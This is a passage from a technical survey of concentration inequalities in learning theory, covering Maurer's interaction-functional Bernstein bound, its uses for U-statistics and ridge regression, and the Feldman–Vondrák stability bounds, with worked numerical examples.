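In a typical sample, $A$ and $B$ are near 0.01 and the sum is about $4\times10^{-10}$. The supremum is $4\times10^{-6}$, ten thousand times as large, and is reached when all 10,000 units fail, which has probability $10^{-20{,}000}$. With this $V$, the margin at $\delta=0.01$ is 0.0063, which is better than the 0.030 from bounded differences but 63 times the quantity the engineer wants to estimate. The true margin is about 0.00005. Replacing the supremum with the mean of $\Sigma^2$ would shrink the variance term from 0.0060 to 0.00006.

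The proof does not permit this replacement directly. It needs the mean of $\Sigma^2(f)$ under the tilted law, which favours samples with a large $f$, and in this example those samples have large $A$ and $B$ and therefore a large variance. One has to show that $\Sigma^2(f)$, or a similar quantity, rarely rises far above its mean. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart gave a theorem of this kind in 2003. It uses the sum of the squared drops in $f$ when one redraws each observation in turn, averaged over the redraws, which has the same mean as $\Sigma^2(f)$. If the exponential moments of this sum satisfy a Bernstein-type bound, its mean can replace the supremum in the tail bound for $f$. However, the exponent has $4E[\Sigma^2(f)]$ where Bernstein's has twice the variance, which widens the margin by a factor of about 1.4, and one has to check the condition on the exponential moments separately for each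 function.

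## A Bernstein inequality for functions that are not sums, 2017 to 2019

Maurer (2017), in *A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction*, replaced the supremum of $\Sigma^2(f)$ in McDiarmid's 1998 theorem with its mean. The result holds for every bounded function of independent observations and needs no separate condition on exponential moments. In exchange, the bound has one extra term, which measures interaction, or how much the effect of changing one observation depends on the others.

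### The interaction functional

Pick two observations $k$ and $l$ and hold the rest fixed. Write $f(y,z)$ for the value of $f$ when observation $k$ equals $y$ and observation $l$ equals $z$. Changing observation $k$ from $y'$ to $y$ has one effect on $f$ when observation $l$ equals $z$ and possibly another when it equals $z'$. The second difference is the gap between the two effects:

$$\Delta_{kl}f=\big[f(y,z)-f(y',z)\big]-\big[f(y,z')-f(y',z')\big].$$

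For a sum, the effect of observation $k$ is the same whatever the others are, so every second difference is zero. Conversely, a function whose second differences all vanish is a sum of functions of single observations. The interaction functional combines the second differences of all pairs into one number:

$$J(f)=\Big(\sup_x\sum_{k\ne l}\,\sup_{y,y',z,z'}(\Delta_{kl}f)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, so $J(f)$ is at most $n$ times the largest second difference. This crude bound is often good enough. In the least-squares example, the gap was an additive part plus $2(\bar Y-\mu)^2$. The additive part has zero second differences, and those of the squared term are $4(y-y')(z-z')/n^2$, so $J\le4/n$ for labels between 0 and 1.

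$J$ does not depend on the distribution of the observations. A smaller version does. Let $f^{l\to z}$ be $f$ with observation $l$ set to $z$, and define

$$J_\mu(f)=2\Big(\sup_x\sum_l\sup_z\sum_{k\ne l}\mathrm{Var}_k\big(f-f^{l\to z}\big)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The variance of a variable is at most a quarter of its squared range, so $J_\mu\le J$. For example, the engineer's estimate $AB$ is the product of two failure rates, each from 5,000 tests. Two tests interact only if they belong to different groups, and then the second difference is at most $1/5000^2$, so $J=0.00028$. $J_\mu$ is only 0.00006, because a unit fails with probability 0.01.

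### The theorem

Suppose, as in McDiarmid's theorem, that $f$ never exceeds its mean over any single observation by more than $b$. Then for every $t>0$

$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2E[\Sigma^2(f)]+(2b/3+J_\mu(f))\,t}\right).$$

The proof gives a slightly sharper margin than this formula. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $f$ exceeds its mean by no more than

$$\sqrt{2E[\Sigma^2(f)]\ln(1/\delta)}+\Big(\frac b3+\frac{J_\mu(f)}2\Big)\ln(1/\delta).$$

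For a sum, $J_\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma^2(f)$ is constant, so the inequality reduces to Bernstein's. For other functions, the variance term is never larger than that of the 1998 theorem, which is never larger than that of the bounded-difference inequality. The new bound can be weaker than these two only because of its last term.

For the engineer's product at $\delta=0.01$, the margin falls from 0.0063 to 0.0005. Most of the remaining margin comes from $b$, which is still a worst-case value because one test has the most effect when every unit in the other group fails.

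The bound on the least-squares gap improves even more. With fair coin labels the gap equals $2(\bar Y-1/2)^2$. The sum of conditional variances reaches $1/n$ when all labels agree, so for $n=10{,}000$ the 1998 theorem gives a margin of 0.030, the same as bounded differences with $c_k=2/n$. The sum's mean is about $1/n^2$, so Maurer's inequality, with $b=1/n$ and $J_\mu=4/n$, gives a margin of 0.0014. The true margin is about 0.0003.

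The theorem is useless when the variables interact strongly. One example is the number of distinct values among 10,000 draws from 20,000 equally likely values. Second differences reach 2 because any two draws can coincide, so $J$ is about 20,000, more than the count can ever be. Coincidences are rare, so $J_\mu$ is only 200, but the margin is still about 610, compared with 152 from McDiarmid's inequality. Maurer gives a condition that separates the good cases from the bad, for a sequence of functions $f_n$ that are scaled like sums and for which $E[\Sigma^2(f_n)]/n$ converges. If $J_\mu(f_n)/\sqrt n$ tends to zero, the bound for $f_n/\sqrt n$ approaches the tail of a normal variable with the limiting variance. For the distinct values, with twice as many possible values as draws, $J_\mu$ is $2\sqrt n$, so the ratio is 2 for every sample size.

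### The proof

Rescale $f$ so that $b=1$, and let $\psi(u)=ue^u-e^u+1$. The entropy method of the previous section bounds the entropy of the tilted law by a tilted mean:

$$S(u)\le\psi(u)\,E_u[\Sigma^2(f)].$$

To replace the tilted mean with an ordinary one, Maurer uses a decoupling inequality that Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart had brought into the entropy method. For any distribution $\nu$ and any function $g$, the mean of $g$ under $\nu$ is at most $D(\nu\|\mu)+\ln E[e^g]$, where the last expectation is under the original law $\mu$. Take the tilted law for $\nu$ and $g=\theta\,\Sigma^2(f)$ with a free number $\theta>0$. The divergence is then the entropy itself, so

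$$\theta\,E_u[\Sigma^2(f)]\le S(u)+\ln E\big[e^{\theta\Sigma^2(f)}\big].$$

The tilted law has disappeared from the last term, but the entropy now stands on the right as well. Inserting this in the first inequality and collecting the entropy terms gives, for $\theta>\psi(u)$,

$$S(u)\,\big(\theta-\psi(u)\big)\le\psi(u)\,\ln E\big[e^{\theta\Sigma^2(f)}\big].$$

It remains to bound the exponential moment of $\Sigma^2(f)$, and here the interaction functional comes in. Fix a sample and an observation $l$. Changing $l$ does not affect $\mathrm{Var}_l(f)$, so only the other conditional variances matter. Let $A$ be their sum, let $B$ be the smallest value this sum can take as observation $l$ varies, and let $z$ be the value of observation $l$ where it does so. The square root of a sum of variances obeys the triangle inequality, like a length. Hence $\sqrt A-\sqrt B\le\sqrt{C_l}$ with $C_l=\sum_{k\ne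 l}\mathrm{Var}_k(f-f^{l\to z})$, and

$$A-B=(\sqrt A-\sqrt B)(\sqrt A+\sqrt B)\le2\sqrt{C_l\,\Sigma^2(f)}.$$

Square this and add over $l$. By the definition of $J_\mu$, the sum of the squared drops of $\Sigma^2(f)$ is at most $J_\mu^2\,\Sigma^2(f)$. So $\Sigma^2(f)$ bounds its own fluctuations, up to the factor $J_\mu^2$. As with the self-bounding functions of the previous section, the Herbst identity turns this into a differential inequality without a supremum, and its solution is

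$$\ln E\big[e^{\theta\Sigma^2(f)}\big]\le\frac{\theta\,E[\Sigma^2(f)]}{1-J_\mu^2\theta/2}\qquad\text{for }\theta<2/J_\mu^2.$$

The choice $\theta=\sqrt{2\psi(u)}/J_\mu$ balances the two losses, one from moving the entropy to the left and one from the denominator just displayed:

$$S(u)\le\frac{\psi(u)}{\big(1-J_\mu\sqrt{\psi(u)/2}\big)^2}\,E[\Sigma^2(f)].$$

Comparing power series shows that $\psi(u)/u^2\le1/\big(2(1-u/3)^2\big)$. With this estimate, the bound on $S(u)/u^2$ becomes $E[\Sigma^2(f)]/\big(2(1-(1/3+J_\mu/2)u)^2\big)$, which has an elementary integral. The Herbst identity then gives

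$$\ln E\big[e^{s(f-E[f])}\big]\le\frac{s^2E[\Sigma^2(f)]}{2\big(1-(1/3+J_\mu/2)s\big)}.$$

This is the exponential moment bound used to prove Bernstein's inequality, with $E[\Sigma^2(f)]$ in place of the variance and $1/3+J_\mu/2$ in place of $1/3$. The Chernoff method completes the proof.

### From the Efron–Stein bound to the true variance

Christian Houdré used second differences in 1997 to bound the excess of $E[\Sigma^2(f)]$ over the variance of $f$ for symmetric functions of identically distributed observations. Maurer proves a version without either restriction. Let $f^{(k)}$ be $f$ with observation $k$ redrawn, and $f^{(kl)}$ the same with both $k$ and $l$ redrawn. Then

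$$E[\Sigma^2(f)]-\mathrm{Var}(f)\le\frac14\sum_{k\ne l}E\Big[\big(f-f^{(k)}-f^{(l)}+f^{(kl)}\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{J(f)^2}4.$$

The number of different faces shown by two tossed fair coins has variance 1/4 and an Efron–Stein bound of 1/2, so the excess is 1/4. The middle expression is 1/2 and the right-hand one is 2. The variance is also at least the sum over $k$ of the variances of $E[f\mid X_k]$, which is zero for the coins.

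Inserting the upper bound in the theorem gives a tail with the true variance:

$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\mathrm{Var}(f)+J^2/2+(2b/3+J_\mu)\,t}\right).$$

If $J$ is of order $1/n$, the correction is of order $1/n^2$, which is negligible compared with a variance of order $1/n$, such as that of an average.

### Averages over pairs and larger groups

The averages over pairs in Hoeffding's paper of 1963 are U-statistics, a class he had introduced in 1948. A U-statistic of order $m$ averages a symmetric function $g$, its kernel, over all groups of $m$ among the $n$ observations:

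$$u=\binom nm^{-1}\sum_{j_1<\dots<j_m}g(X_{j_1},\dots,X_{j_m}).$$

Kendall's rank correlation is an example of order 2. If each observation is a person's height and weight, the kernel is $+1$ when the taller of two people is also the heavier and $-1$ otherwise.

The interaction functional $J$ is easy to bound when the kernel lies between $-1$ and $1$. Only groups that contain both $k$ and $l$ contribute to a second difference. They make up a fraction $m(m-1)/(n(n-1))$ of all groups, and each contributes at most 4, so $J$ is at most $4m^2/n$. Similarly, $b$ is at most $2m/n$.

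The variance term depends on what one observation does on average. Let $h(y)$ be the mean of the kernel when one argument equals $y$ and the others are random, and call the variance $\sigma_1^2$ of $h(X)$ the projected variance. Then $E[\Sigma^2(u)]$ is close to $m^2\sigma_1^2/n$, and Maurer obtains

$$P\big(|u-E[u]|>t\big)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{nt^2}{2m^2\sigma_1^2+\frac{m^2(m-1)^2}{n-m}+\frac{16m^2t}3}\right).$$

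Suppose height and weight disagree for at most one pair of people in 200. The projected variance is then at most 0.01. For 10,000 people and $\delta=0.01$, the two-sided deviation bound is about 0.014, compared with 0.065 from McDiarmid's inequality with $c_k=4/n$. Part of the 0.014 comes from simplified constants. The sharper bound in the proof, with the exact values of $b$ and $J$, is about 0.009, of which the variance contributes 0.0065.

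Miguel Arcones published a bound with the same leading variance term in 1995, but its coefficient of $t$ grows like $2^{m+2}m^m$ instead of $16m^2/3$. The table keeps the setting above and varies the order $m$ of the statistic.

| Order $m$ | Maurer | Arcones | McDiarmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.52 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 9.8 | 0.13 |

The last entry for Arcones is vacuous, since $u$ can never be more than 2 from its mean. His bound is smaller than Maurer's only for tiny deviations, because it lacks the middle term of Maurer's denominator. At order 2, Maurer's bound is smaller once $(n-m)t$ reaches 0.12, which is a deviation of 0.000012 for 10,000 observations.

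Hoeffding's own variance-based inequality for U-statistics has small constants, but because he divided the sample into $n/m$ separate groups, it uses the full variance of the kernel instead of the projected variance. The full variance is at least $m$ times the projected variance and can be much larger. For a kernel of order 2 with variance 1 and projected variance 0.01, his method gives a deviation of 0.046, more than three times Maurer's.

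### Ridge regression

The second application of the theorem is to the generalisation gap. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty. The inputs $x_i$ are vectors of length at most 1, the labels $y_i$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the algorithm returns the $w$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad0<\lambda<1.$$

(The penalty has no factor 1/2 here, unlike in the earlier section on stability.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, Maurer shows that

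$$R-\hat R\le E[R-\hat R]+\sqrt{2E\big[\Sigma^2(R-\hat R)\big]\ln(1/\delta)}+\frac{c\,\lambda^{-3}\ln(1/\delta)}n,$$

where $c$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For fixed $\lambda$ the mean gap is of order $1/n$, by the stability argument of 2002, so in a large sample the middle term dominates.

The middle term reflects how much the gap changes when one observation is redrawn. The redraw replaces that observation's loss in the empirical risk and shifts $w$ slightly, but the effect of the shift nearly cancels, as in the section on first uses. For fixed $\lambda$ and large $n$, the sum of conditional variances is therefore close to the variance of the loss divided by $n$, just as for a predictor chosen in advance. If the loss has variance 0.01, the middle term tends to Bernstein's 0.0030 at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. This is the first bound in the line of work that began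 with Bousquet and Elisseeff to be smaller when the learner's losses have low variance.

The last term makes the bound weak when $\lambda$ is small, and practitioners usually let $\lambda$ fall as the sample grows. At $n=10{,}000$, the factor $\lambda^{-3}/n$ is 0.0008 for $\lambda=0.5$, 0.1 for $\lambda=0.1$, and 100 for $\lambda=1/\sqrt n=0.01$. A predictor that always answers zero has a true risk of at most 1, so the bound is useless at $\lambda=0.01$. The term vanishes only if $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$.

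The power $-3$ comes from differentiating the minimiser $w=(G+\lambda)^{-1}g$, where the matrix $G$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ and the vector $g$ is the average of $y_ix_i$. Each derivative of the inverse brings in another factor $1/\lambda$. Changing one observation shifts $w$ by at most order $\lambda^{-3/2}/n$, and the mixed second derivative is at most of order $\lambda^{-5/2}/n^2$. For the gap, the corresponding orders are $\lambda^{-2}/n$ and $\lambda^{-3}/n^2$, and multiplying the second by $n$ gives a bound on $J$ of order $\lambda^{-3}/n$. Maurer calls the dependence on $\lambda^{-3}$ a major drawback, attributes it to his "very crude method" of bounding $J$, and thinks that a better method might give $\lambda^{-2}/n$.

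Even so, the bound improves on McDiarmid's inequality over a wide range of $\lambda$. With first differences of order $\lambda^{-2}/n$, McDiarmid's margin is of order $\lambda^{-2}/\sqrt n$. The last term of the new bound is $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$ times that, up to constants, so it is smaller when $\lambda$ is above $1/\sqrt n$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $n=10^4$, the new term is of order 0.1 and McDiarmid's margin is of order 1.

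### Classification, and the need for smoothness

A companion paper, *A Second-order Look at Stability and Generalization* (Maurer, 2017), proved a bound of the same Bernstein type for linear classifiers with a squared-length penalty, assuming a differentiable loss. Maurer and Pontil (2018) quote a version in *Empirical bounds for functions with weak interactions* that requires the loss to be convex and three times differentiable. The first differences of the gap are then of order $\lambda^{-3/2}/n$ and the second differences of order $\lambda^{-4}/n^2$. The last term of the bound therefore has order $\lambda^{-4}/n$, which equals 1 at $\lambda=0.1$ and $n=10{,}000$. Up to constants, this term is smaller than McDiarmid's margin only when $\lambda$ is above $n^{-1/5}$, which is 0.16 for the same $n$.

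The smoothness assumption excludes the support vector machine, whose loss has a kink. A kink can make the interaction functional too large to be useful even when the learner is simple. The coin-toss learner from the section on first uses picks $w=100\bar Z$ and cuts it off at $\pm1$. Near the cut-off, one more head either moves $w$ by 0.02 or does not move it at all, depending on the other tosses. For a fair coin, the second differences of the gap there are about 0.0001 for half of all pairs of tosses, compared with only 0.000004 well inside the range. Both $J$ and $J_\mu$ are therefore about 0.7, and the margin at $\delta=0.01$ exceeds 1.6, although the true gap is below 0.013. The cut-off matters in perhaps a third of all samples, but the supremum in $J_\mu$ depends only on the worst of them.

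Uniform stability does not help here, because it limits first differences but barely constrains second ones. Accordingly, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, describe Maurer's result for learning algorithms as covering a restricted class under several smoothness assumptions on the loss.

### Estimating the variance from the sample

A bound that contains $E[\Sigma^2(f)]$ is useful in practice only if that quantity can be estimated. Maurer and Pontil extended their estimate for averages, mentioned in section one, to functions with weak interactions. For these functions there are constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ such that no single replacement changes $f$ by more than $a_1/n$ and no second difference exceeds $a_2/n^2$. Averages of numbers between 0 and 1 have constants 1 and 0, and U-statistics have $2m$ and $4m^2$. As $n$ grows, such a function approaches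 a sum $n$ times as fast as it approaches a constant.

Their estimator $v_f$ needs one extra observation, for $n+1$ in total. For each pair $i\ne j$, it compares the value of $f$ on the $n$ observations other than the $j$-th with its value after the $j$-th observation replaces the $i$-th. The squared difference is a valid sample of the effect of redrawing observation $i$, because the replacement is a fresh draw. The estimator adds these squares over all pairs and divides by $2(n+1)$. Its mean is $E[\Sigma^2(f)]$, and when $f$ is an average it reduces to the usual sample variance divided by $n$.

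The estimator also bounds its own fluctuations, so the self-bounding argument applies once more. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Big|\sqrt{E[\Sigma^2(f)]}-\sqrt{v_f}\Big|\le\frac{\sqrt{(2a_1^2+8a_2^2)\ln(2/\delta)}}n.$$

For an average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, the error at $\delta=0.01$ is 0.0003, while the standard deviation itself can be as large as 0.005. Combining the estimate with the Bernstein-type theorem gives a bound with no unknown variance:

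$$f\le E[f]+\sqrt{2v_f\ln(2/\delta)}+\frac{(8a_1/3+5a_2)\ln(2/\delta)}n.$$

The constants are large enough that the bound barely improves on McDiarmid's at $n=10{,}000$. For the U-statistic of order 2 with projected variance 0.01, the margin is about 0.055, compared with McDiarmid's one-sided 0.061. At a million observations, it is 0.0011, compared with 0.0061. In 2010, Thomas Peel, Sandrine Anthoine and Liva Ralaivola had given bounds for U-statistics that estimate the variance from the data. Maurer and Pontil consider those bounds weaker than their own, except for one version when $m/n$ is large and the projected variance is not close to zero.

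This estimator is hard to use on a trained predictor for two reasons. First, computing $v_f$ takes about $(n+1)^2$ evaluations of $f$, which for a learning algorithm means up to 100 million training runs at $n=10{,}000$. Maurer and Pontil have in mind cases where data are expensive and computing is not, such as surveys or tissue samples. Second, the generalisation gap contains the unknown true risk. The estimator applies directly to the empirical risk of the learned predictor, but applying it to the gap would require further data to approximate the true risk.

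The same two constants control how close $f$ is to a normal variable. If the standard deviation of $f$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the distance to normality shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. This distance is the largest difference between the means of $h(W)$ and $h(Z)$, where $W$ is the standardised $f$, $Z$ is standard normal, and $h$ is any function with $|h(x)-h(y)|\le|x-y|$. The theorem still gives convergence if the standard deviation falls faster, as long as it stays above order $n^{-p}$ for some $p<2/3$. It does not cover the least-squares gap for fair coin labels, whose standard deviation is about $0.7/n$. After rescaling, that gap follows the distribution of a squared normal variable in the limit.

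Weighted averages of the sorted sample also qualify if the weights vary smoothly with rank, as in a trimmed mean with soft edges or a smoothed median. For example, a smoothed median that ignores the lowest and highest 40% of the data, with weights that fall linearly from a peak at the middle rank to zero at the cutoffs, has $a_1=10$ and $a_2=100$. Both constants grow without limit as the window narrows and the statistic approaches the median. Smooth functions of weakly interacting functions are also weakly interacting. Maurer and Pontil apply this rule to the Gibbs algorithm, where the constants grow with the inverse temperature $\beta$.

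### Choosing among many predictors with a nonlinear criterion

The Rademacher bound of 2002 applies when an algorithm picks the predictor with the best average loss. Some criteria are not averages over individual examples. In web search, for instance, the goal may be to find the ranking function with the highest probability of scoring a random relevant page above a random irrelevant one. That probability is the area under the ROC curve, and its natural estimate is an average over all pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant page.

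Maurer and Pontil (2019), in *Uniform Concentration and Symmetrization for Weak Interactions*, extended the symmetrisation argument to such criteria. Let $f$ be a function of the $n$ scores $h(X_1),\dots,h(X_n)$. Let $M_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ be the largest change in $f$ per unit of change in one score, and let $J_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ be $n$ times the largest second difference per unit of change in one score. Then

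$$E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big(E[f(h(X))]-f(h(X))\big)\le\sqrt{2\pi}\,\big(2M_{\mathrm{Lip}}+J_{\mathrm{Lip}}\big)\,E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^ng_i\,h(X_i),$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables in place of random signs. For an average, $M_{\mathrm{Lip}}=1/n$ and $J_{\mathrm{Lip}}=0$, and the older inequality returns with an extra factor of 2. McDiarmid's inequality then adds the usual margin for the fluctuation of the supremum.

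Swapping an observation with its copy only reverses the sign of one term in a sum, but in a nonlinear $f$ it also changes the effect of every other observation, which makes the proof difficult. Maurer and Pontil therefore write $f(x)-f(x')$ as a sum of $n$ averaged differences, arranged so that swapping $x_k$ and $x_k'$ reverses the sign of the $k$-th difference and leaves all later ones unchanged. Each difference still depends on all the scores, but $J_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ limits how much. A comparison theorem for normal variables then replaces this sum with the simple one on the right.

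For the ranking problem with equally many relevant and irrelevant pages, $M_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le2L/n$ and $J_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le8L/n$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the smooth function that replaces the yes-or-no comparison of two scores. The method is attractive because these two bounds take only a few lines to check, but the resulting guarantee is much looser than for classification. For linear scores with $w$ and inputs of length at most 1, $L=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the gap is $0.30+0.04$, compared with 0.035 for classification. Stéphan Clémençon, Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis had obtained similar bounds in 2008 by methods specific to U-statistics, with faster rates under extra assumptions.

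Maurer and Pontil sketch two more uses: clustering that uses a soft threshold to ignore the worst-fitting quarter of the data, and learning a representation of the inputs on which ridge regression then works well. The problem with small $\lambda$ is worse in the second, because $J_{\mathrm{Lip}}$, of order $\lambda^{-3}/n$, multiplies a supremum that typically grows like $\sqrt n$. The product is of order $\lambda^{-3}/\sqrt n$, so it is small only if $\lambda$ stays well above $n^{-1/6}$, which is about 0.2 for 10,000 observations.

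### Second differences in later work

Second differences are also used in cross-validation, which trains an algorithm repeatedly on part of the data, tests it on the rest and averages the errors. A confidence interval for this average requires a central limit theorem. If the interval is meant to cover the algorithm's mean risk, which is a fixed number, it must account for the randomness of the training sets as well as that of the test points. The trained predictor's risk must then be nearly additive in the training observations. In 2020, Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou stated a condition of this kind, called second-order stability, which limits the second differences of the loss at a test point.

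*Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022) proves that stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses has this property, and adds technical conditions that the earlier work lacked. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reduces the question to bounding differences of the parameters. If the loss has bounded slope and curvature, its second difference is at most a constant times the second difference of the parameter vector, plus a constant times the square of the first difference. Bounding the second difference of the parameters again requires an extra derivative of the training loss, because its curvature has to vary smoothly.

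*Concentration and Moment Inequalities for General Functions of Independent Random Variables* (Li and Liu, 2024) derives a Bernstein-type bound differently, by controlling the moments of $f$ directly. This allows heavy-tailed observations that have no exponential moments. For bounded observations, however, the method requires a bound on every conditional variance over all samples, which is stricter even than McDiarmid's 1998 condition, and Li and Liu acknowledge that their constants are larger. For an average of 10,000 terms with variance 0.01, their margin at $\delta=0.01$ is 0.057, while Maurer's theorem gives 0.0032, the same as Bernstein's inequality.

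## Better bounds for stable algorithms, 2018 to 2020

Maurer's theorem for trained predictors requires a smooth loss and a fairly large λ. Uniform stability covers many more algorithms, but the bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff derived from it in 2002 exceeds 1 when γ is near $1/\sqrt n$. That value of γ gives the best guarantee on the mean excess risk for both regularised learning and stochastic gradient descent.

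### Stochastic gradient descent

Each step of stochastic gradient descent picks one training observation at random and moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient of the loss on that observation. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compared two runs that make the same random picks on samples differing in one observation. If γ is defined using the loss averaged over the random picks, then for smooth convex losses and steps that are not too long it obeys the same bound as for full gradient descent, $(2L^2/n)\sum_t\alpha_t$, where the $\alpha_t$ are the step lengths. The only change in the argument is that each step uses the differing observation with probability $1/n$, whereas full gradient descent always uses it with weight $1/n$.

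More training therefore lowers the training error but makes the algorithm less stable. Take $L=1$, a starting point within distance 1 of the best parameters, and $T$ steps of constant length α. The average of the parameter vectors over these steps has a mean training error within $1/(2\alpha T)+\alpha/2$ of the minimum, and its γ is at most $\alpha T/n$. Hardt and colleagues chose α to minimise the sum of these terms, which bounds the mean excess risk. Earlier analyses covered only a single pass over the data, because they needed a fresh observation at every step. With 10,000 observations, the sum is 0.017 after one pass, where γ is 0.0058, and 0.0145 after ten passes, where γ is 0.0069. At these values of γ, however, the 2002 bound on the gap is 1.8 and 2.1.

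If every loss is strongly convex with constant λ, each step on a shared observation brings the two runs closer together, and γ is at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ however long the training lasts. If the loss is not convex, a step on a shared observation can multiply the distance between the runs by up to $1+B\alpha_t$, where $B$ is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance. For this case, Hardt and colleagues used the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the observation that differs, which happens within the first $t$ steps with probability at most $t/n$. If the step lengths shrink like $a/t$, the later steps are too short to separate the runs much, and γ is of order $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$, where $q=aB$. For $a=B=L=1$, the full bound is 0.028 after one pass over 10,000 observations and 0.09 after ten.

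They also trained neural networks on pairs of data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the parameters grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and halving the step length roughly halved the gap. Their theorems concern the mean gap, and they left open high-probability bounds, which must also account for the algorithm's own randomness.

### From the gap to the excess risk

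For regularised learning, one can compare stability bounds by the excess risk that they guarantee. Assume as before that $L=1$, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that $w$ stays in a ball of radius 1. Let $\hat w$ be the learned parameter vector and $w^*$ the one with the smallest true risk. Then

$$R(\hat w)-R(w^*)=\big[R(\hat w)-\hat R(\hat w)\big]+\big[\hat R(\hat w)-\hat R(w^*)\big]+\big[\hat R(w^*)-R(w^*)\big].$$

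The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is at most $\lambda/2$, because $\hat w$ minimises the training loss plus the penalty. The third involves a fixed predictor, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. A larger $\lambda$ raises the bound on the second bracket and lowers the bound on the first, because $\gamma=2/(\lambda n)$. The best $\lambda$ makes these two bounds about equal.

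The 2002 bound is of order $\gamma\sqrt n = 1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$, which equals $\lambda$ at $\lambda=n^{-1/4}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the best guarantee, including constants, is an excess risk of 0.39 at $\lambda=0.36$, while the bound on the mean excess risk is 0.02 at $\lambda=0.02$. For gradient descent with $T$ steps of length $1/\sqrt T$, the same calculation gives about $\sqrt n$ steps, or 100, but the bound on the mean is smallest after about 10,000 steps.

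Feldman and Vondrák improved the bound on the gap twice. The table omits constants.

| Year | Bound on the gap | Best λ | Guaranteed excess risk | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt n+1/\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as much |
| 2018 | $\sqrt\gamma+1/\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)+1/\sqrt n$ | $\ln n/\sqrt n$ | $\ln(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$ | slightly over 4 times as much |

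No algorithm can improve on the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for these problems in general, so the 2019 result is optimal up to the logarithm. It also proved a 2010 conjecture of Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan, who had a high-probability bound of order $1/\sqrt{\delta n}$ for regularised learning and expected that its dependence on δ could be made much weaker.

### The 2018 bound

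For losses between 0 and 1, Feldman and Vondrák proved in 2018 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\le8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma+\frac1n\Big)\ln\frac8\delta}.$$

The proof adapts a technique of Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer from differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one observation changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The proof uses $m$ independent samples of size $n$, with the algorithm trained on each. Let $E$ be the mean of the largest of the $m$ gaps, counted as zero if all are negative. Then a single gap exceeds $2E$ with probability at most $\ln2/m$. For $\delta=0.01$, $m=70$ is enough, and the remaining step is to bound $E$.

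To do so, pick one of the copies at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon\cdot\text{gap}/(2\Delta))$, where $\Delta=2\gamma+1/n$ is the most that one observation can change a gap. This rule favours large gaps, and the mean gap of the selected copy is within $(2\Delta/\varepsilon)\ln(m+1)$ of $E$. The rule is also ε-differentially private. One can therefore repeat the exchange argument that bounds the mean gap by γ: swapping a training observation with a new one changes the selection probabilities by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ and each loss by at most γ. Hence the selected copy has a mean gap of at most $e^\varepsilon-1+\gamma$, and

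$$E\le e^\varepsilon-1+\gamma+\frac{2\Delta}\varepsilon\ln(m+1).$$

Choosing ε near $\sqrt{\Delta\ln(m+1)}$ balances the terms and gives the square root in the theorem. The copies and the selection are used only in the proof, and the learning algorithm does not change.

An algorithm is also stable if each individual prediction it makes is ε-differentially private with respect to the training data. The expected loss at every test point is then uniformly stable with $\gamma=e^\varepsilon-1$, so the bounds apply however rich the class of predictors is.

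In the same paper, Feldman and Vondrák proved that the mean square of the gap is at most $16\gamma^2+2/n$, improving the earlier bound of $6\gamma+1/(2n)$. For $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound on the root mean square falls from 0.25 to 0.042. The new root mean square bound is of order $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$, which some stable algorithms reach, so it suggested that the tail bound could also be linear in $\gamma$.

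### The 2019 bound

Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, confirmed this up to logarithms. Their proof gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|R(A(S))-\hat R(A(S))\big|\le32\gamma\ln\Big(\frac{5n^3}\delta\Big)\log_2n+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}n}.$$

It combines two operations. Both start by subtracting from each loss its mean over new data, which makes the generalisation gap an average of centred losses.

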